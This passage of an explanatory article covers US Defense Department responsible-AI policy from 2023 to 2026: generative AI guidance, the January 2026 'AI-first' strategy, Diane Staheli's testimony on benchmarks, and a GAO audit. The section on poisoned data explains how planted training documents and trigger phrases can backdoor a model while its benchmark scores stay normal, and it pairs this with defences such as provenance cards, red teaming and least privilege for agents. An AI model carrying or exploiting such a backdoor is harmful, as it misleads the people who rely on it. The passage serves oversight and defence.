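When the Toolkit came out, the DoD was already dealing with generative AI, which the Toolkit fit less well than other kinds of AI. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, and ChatGPT had made it popular less than a year before. In August 2023 Hicks set up Task Force Lima, led by the CDAO, to assess these systems, coordinate the department's work on them and recommend where to use them. In a speech that November, she said that most commercial systems based on large language models were not yet mature enough to comply with the ethics principles, but that the department had found more than 180 uses in which such tools could help under supervision, such as debugging software and summarizing text. The task force ended in December 2024, and the CDAO started the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to run pilot projects.

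Johnson's division also issued the department's policy on generative AI, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*. The policy set out how DoD components should deal with the risks. In December 2024, the CDAO released a generative AI version of the Toolkit to turn the policy into specific assessments and tools for project leaders. The new version kept the structure and much of the content of the original. Radha Plumb, who by then headed the CDAO, said translating rules into a toolkit would help the department deploy new capabilities quickly.

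Much of the original toolkit still applies to generative AI. In 2023 the CDAO already asked whether the human feedback used to refine a model might be biased or out of date, a question mainly about language models. It also asked about synthetic data. If the harbor team had used an image generator to produce its fog pictures, for instance, it would have had to check whether training on artificial fog prepares a model for real fog.

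Performance is harder to measure for generative AI. A tester can count the ships an image classifier misses, because each picture either contains a ship or doesn't. But an intelligence report may have dozens of acceptable summaries, and a language model may also write a fluent one that includes a fact that isn't in the report. A project could make invented facts a Statement of Concern and have analysts compare every sentence in a sample of summaries with the original reports. That would work, but it would take far longer than counting missed ships, and someone would have to decide how many invented facts are too many.

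The "reliable" principle causes another difficulty because it requires "explicit, well-defined uses". The harbor model has one use, but an officer can ask a general-purpose chatbot to draft a contract and then to compare two battle plans. Testing the chatbot on the first task provides only weak evidence about how well it will do the second. The CDAO asks every team what could go wrong if people use its system for something other than its original purpose, which people will do with a chatbot from the start.

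## The program and Staheli's views on testing, 2024 to 2026

Staheli went from the Pentagon to the White House, where she was Assistant Director for AI Applications at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Constellation Research, she led work there on AI research for public missions and on AI risk management. She also worked for the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president, and was a visiting research fellow at NIST, whose risk framework the Toolkit's designers had used. *Diane Staheli, MIT Lincoln Laboratory*, a short biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, lists these posts without dates. By April 2026 she was back at Lincoln Laboratory as a senior member of its technical staff.

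The program she had led also moved in August 2025, when the DoD placed the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), some analysts warned that this could sideline the department's AI work. But Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy chief, said the change was letting the office "move much more quickly". The new position may both help the CDAO deliver software and make it harder to get other offices to finish their share of the Pathway, since an office that answers to the deputy secretary is harder to ignore.

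### The January 2026 strategy

In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memo dated January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the DoD. Hegseth argued that AI will change the character of war within a decade and that the United States is in a race, which it leads because of its AI companies, computing power, capital markets and two decades of combat data. He argued that the country could waste that lead if the department is slow to use these advantages.

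Hegseth told his staff that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behavior matches what people intend, and in that sense he was telling commanders to accept AI that sometimes does the wrong thing. But in a government memo it could also mean agreement among offices, in which case he was making an ordinary complaint about bureaucracy.

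His instructions on testing are clearer. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" to fast fielding, along with security authorizations, contracting and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board, meeting monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. The CDAO must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It must also measure how quickly the main projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects the mission. Usage and mission effect will largely decide which projects get money.

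Measuring the effect on missions is close to what Staheli wanted in 2022, when she said that counting finished tasks was not enough. Usage is a worse measure because users can rely on an untrustworthy system, and the people running a project have little reason to discourage this if the project's survival depends on its usage figures.

The 30-day rule also affects the testing of chatbots, where a test of one task reveals little about another. A team that has spent weeks checking how a model summarizes intelligence reports would have to repeat at least part of that work for each new version. GenAI.mil, one of the strategy's seven leading projects, is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Another, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where mistakes are far more serious than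 in a summary.

Hegseth redefined responsible AI in one paragraph, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He said the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". He gave the CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for objectivity, which would become a primary criterion for buying models. The department must also use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a supplier's list of what customers may not do with its model, and it can forbid legal uses. Within 180 days, every contract for AI services was to include standard language permitting "any lawful use".

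The contract language can reasonably be defended. A government, unlike a software company, answers to voters and courts for how its military fights, and a commander would not want to discover during an operation that a vendor's terms prohibit the next step. But lawfulness is a lower standard than the five principles, because a system can be legal and still be poorly tested or impossible to audit. If suppliers drop their own limits, more depends on the department's internal checks, which officials are to speed up or waive under the same memo.

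The objectivity requirement overlaps with the "equitable" principle, since a model with a political slant is biased. But the two could conflict if a developer adjusts a model because it makes more mistakes about one group of people than another. Under the principle, this is a deliberate step against unintended bias, but a procurement officer might see it as ideological tuning, and the memo contains no test for telling them apart.

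Hegseth neither repealed the principles nor mentioned them. The CDAO presents them as a continuing commitment on its web page *Responsible AI*, though the page is undated and may be older than the memo. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides better evidence. In October 2026, its *Artificial Intelligence* still described Responsible AI as the DoD's approach to implementing the principles.

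The principles are less secure than they were, however. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his memo, which gives officials grounds to rewrite whatever conflicts with it. And because the principles rest on a memo that an earlier secretary signed in 2020, a later secretary could withdraw them by memo. Much also depends on the Barrier Removal Board. It could cut duplicate paperwork and waits for a test site without changing the tests, which would not weaken the "reliable" principle's requirement for testing throughout a system's life. It could also waive the tests, if no law requires them.

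The main argument against the strategy comes from the DoD itself. Its 2022 Pathway says Responsible AI speeds up adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they have no grounds to trust. GAO repeated this reasoning when it wrote that responsible development is critical if warfighters are to adopt AI "quickly and confidently". If that is right, the time saved by skipping tests is lost later, when operators abandon a tool after it fails in use. Hegseth's answer is that operators should try systems early and developers should fix them within days, much as Cloudbreak's developers delivered their export function. That worked for a spreadsheet export, but it suits AI that picks targets much less well, because the first serious failure may kill someone.

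### What Staheli told Congress's China commission

On April 30, 2026, Staheli testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of economic ties with China. The hearing and much of her statement were about Chinese data strategy. In her written testimony, *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Staheli, 2026), she argued that cheap, openly available Chinese models spread easily into factories, warehouses and robots, and that these deployments produce data about what works in the physical world, which can train better models. She did not assess the DoD's Responsible AI program or mention the January strategy in that testimony, and her remarks on testing were about AI in general.

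She thought benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, were among the areas of AI most in need of scientific progress. Too many test similar skills in slightly different formats. Once a benchmark becomes well known, developers tune their models, data and prompts to it, so scores rise without the models necessarily improving at anything else. Companies report results selectively and use them in marketing. Small changes to a prompt, a sampling setting or a scoring script can alter a result, and many developers don't publish those details, so outsiders often can't reproduce it. Some benchmarks also depend on proprietary software or data. Staheli didn't estimate how much these problems inflate scores, though an estimate would matter to a buyer choosing between two models ten points apart.

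Even an honest benchmark might not help that buyer. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's transcript, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), Staheli was asked whether the government should settle for "good enough" AI. She answered that benchmarks are "very broad, general testing". She said that no established testing regime tells people which metrics a model has to meet for their particular application, and that there are no standard methods or places for that testing.

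SHIELD avoids this problem by having each team choose its own metrics, so the invented harbor team had to decide for itself that 90% was enough in fog. Under a shared regime, the team might at least have seen what other ports required and how they measured it.

To address the problems with benchmarks, she proposed independent evaluators, which could be public bodies, consortia or accredited companies. They would run tests under published, standardized procedures and report the results without commercial spin. She also wanted more research on evaluation, such as whether a benchmark measures what its designers think it does and how to detect whether a model has already seen the questions.

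These aims conflict slightly. Other researchers can reproduce a test most easily when all of it is public, but developers can then train on it. An evaluator could publish the procedure and scoring rules and keep the questions secret, but outsiders would have to take part of the result on trust. That is presumably why she insisted on impartial evaluators.

Staheli also raised a problem with testing when the commission's chair asked the witnesses about cooperation with allies. She said people overlook the data needed to test AI. Defense contractors and startups had reported that government mission data was sometimes hard to get. They need it both to build their products and to find out whether those products are robust, reliable and representative of the missions they will serve. A startup might have had only pictures from clear summer days, and so could not have tested in fog as the harbor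 team did.

If companies get better access to mission data, the government could hold some back for an evaluator, because a company that trains on all the data it receives has none left for a fair test. The January strategy may help testers get data, although it shows impatience with testing. Hegseth authorized the CDAO to release any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and an office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify its refusal to the under secretary. A startup whose staff have no security clearances would still be unable to get the data.

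On the "good enough" question, Staheli distinguished between national strategy for security and for the wider economy. For national security, she wanted the government to attend to the best frontier models, to avoid technological surprise and preserve the American advantage. In the wider economy, cost is one of the main drivers of adoption. Where connections are slow and most people go online by phone, as in parts of Africa, a small model that runs on the phone may spread faster than a better one that needs a data center. She therefore suggested using cost, alongside benchmarks, to predict how far Chinese AI will spread. Within government, she said, officials should match the technology to the use. This complicates her distinction, since much of a defense ministry's work is ordinary office work, for which a cheaper model may be enough.

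### Poisoned data and unsafe agents

Benchmarks miss some faults entirely. In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading material where developers are likely to collect training data, such as public web pages. The model may then learn a false association, or respond in a particular way when its input contains a trigger phrase. Staheli cited recent research in which as few as 250 documents were enough to poison a model. A poisoned model can still do well on nearly every task, so its benchmark scores may look normal and the fault may last a long time.

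Staheli thought American developers shared a vulnerability to data poisoning because many of them draw on overlapping copies of the same collection of web pages. Someone who corrupted that collection could affect several supposedly independent models at once, so comparing two of them to check an answer would protect a buyer less than it seemed. She stressed that poisoning is a general problem, not a specifically Chinese one, and that mislabeled or low-quality data can cause similar faults without an attacker.

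Her first defense was better documentation. She wanted model and data cards to state at least roughly where the training data came from and how the developer collected and filtered it. She accepted that companies would keep full datasets secret, but thought even rough information would help investigators trace a fault and warn others who had used the same source. This applies the "traceable" principle to suppliers. The DoD can require its own teams to write such cards, but for a commercial model it depends on what the company is willing to disclose or the contract requires.

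She also wanted organizations to treat models as software components that may carry malicious code, not as harmless data files. Organizations should scan models, check their origin and keep an inventory of those in use. Experts should attack systems to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. AI agents can do some of this probing while people interpret the results, and people who find a flaw should report it through a process like the existing one for ordinary software.

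For AI agents that can act on other systems, Staheli recommended least privilege, the old security rule that a program gets access only to what its task requires. For example, an agent that summarizes maintenance records needs to read the records, but not to change them or reach the rest of the network. She also recommended that operators isolate agents from host systems and log what they do. These measures limit the damage when an agent fails, though they don't make it more reliable. They are valuable when nobody has a good way to test the agent for the job.

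### The October 2026 audit

GAO published its report on October 14, 2026, after a two-year audit. The Senate had asked it to review how the DoD was carrying out and overseeing its responsible AI guidance. From June 12 to August 14, 2025, GAO surveyed ten components, asking each about one use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the components as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

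CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026 and that the true number was probably higher. The Pathway's tasks in 2022 had included an inventory, which was evidently still incomplete. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent all of the department's uses of AI.

The components had done better at setting up oversight bodies than at applying the tenets to particular systems. Nine of the ten had established, or begun to establish, an oversight body in their guidance. But according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that no requirement for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven said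 someone would.

Some of these answers may reflect who filled in the survey. A program manager could have strict reliability requirements without connecting them to a tenet in a policy document. Not knowing whether anyone will monitor a system is harder to excuse, because monitoring needs a budget and staff that someone should have planned for. The survey predates the January strategy by about five months, so the strategy cannot have caused these gaps.

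The Working Council also stopped meeting before the Trump administration took office, and it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including writing the generative AI toolkit and contributing to a government-wide effort on AI risk management.

Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had problems that collaboration could have eased. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work on the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other components while building its own governance structure. The council was meeting again but had no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse a second time.

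The CDAO was also short of staff. A 2023 memo had authorized ten Responsible AI positions there, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported that figure. With 378 known uses, each person had 126 to cover, compared with about 38 if all ten positions had been filled. The components were always supposed to do most of the work themselves, but three people cannot review many evaluation plans, run the council and keep a toolkit up to date. In April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway came out, CDAO records showed 29 of its 64 lines of effort as incomplete.

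The press accounts of the audit contain no figure for how many projects use the Toolkit. The nearest evidence is a Marine Corps complaint that Responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment, where some of the most sensitive military systems run. The Air Force reported that it had too little insight into the data and algorithms behind its industry partners' proprietary models, the same lack of disclosure Staheli had described to the commission.

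GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the Responsible AI Division's workforce needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the DoD to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing. One of these was to set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The DoD had only partly agreed with it. In August 2024, the department planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money. GAO had received no further update as of September 2025.

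The DoD accepted both new recommendations in an email. A charter should be easy to write, but the staffing recommendation will be harder to carry out because CDAO officials had told the auditors that the office was unlikely to fill its vacancies while it was restructuring. On October 24, EconoTimes reported that both recommendations were still open and that GAO had set no completion date.
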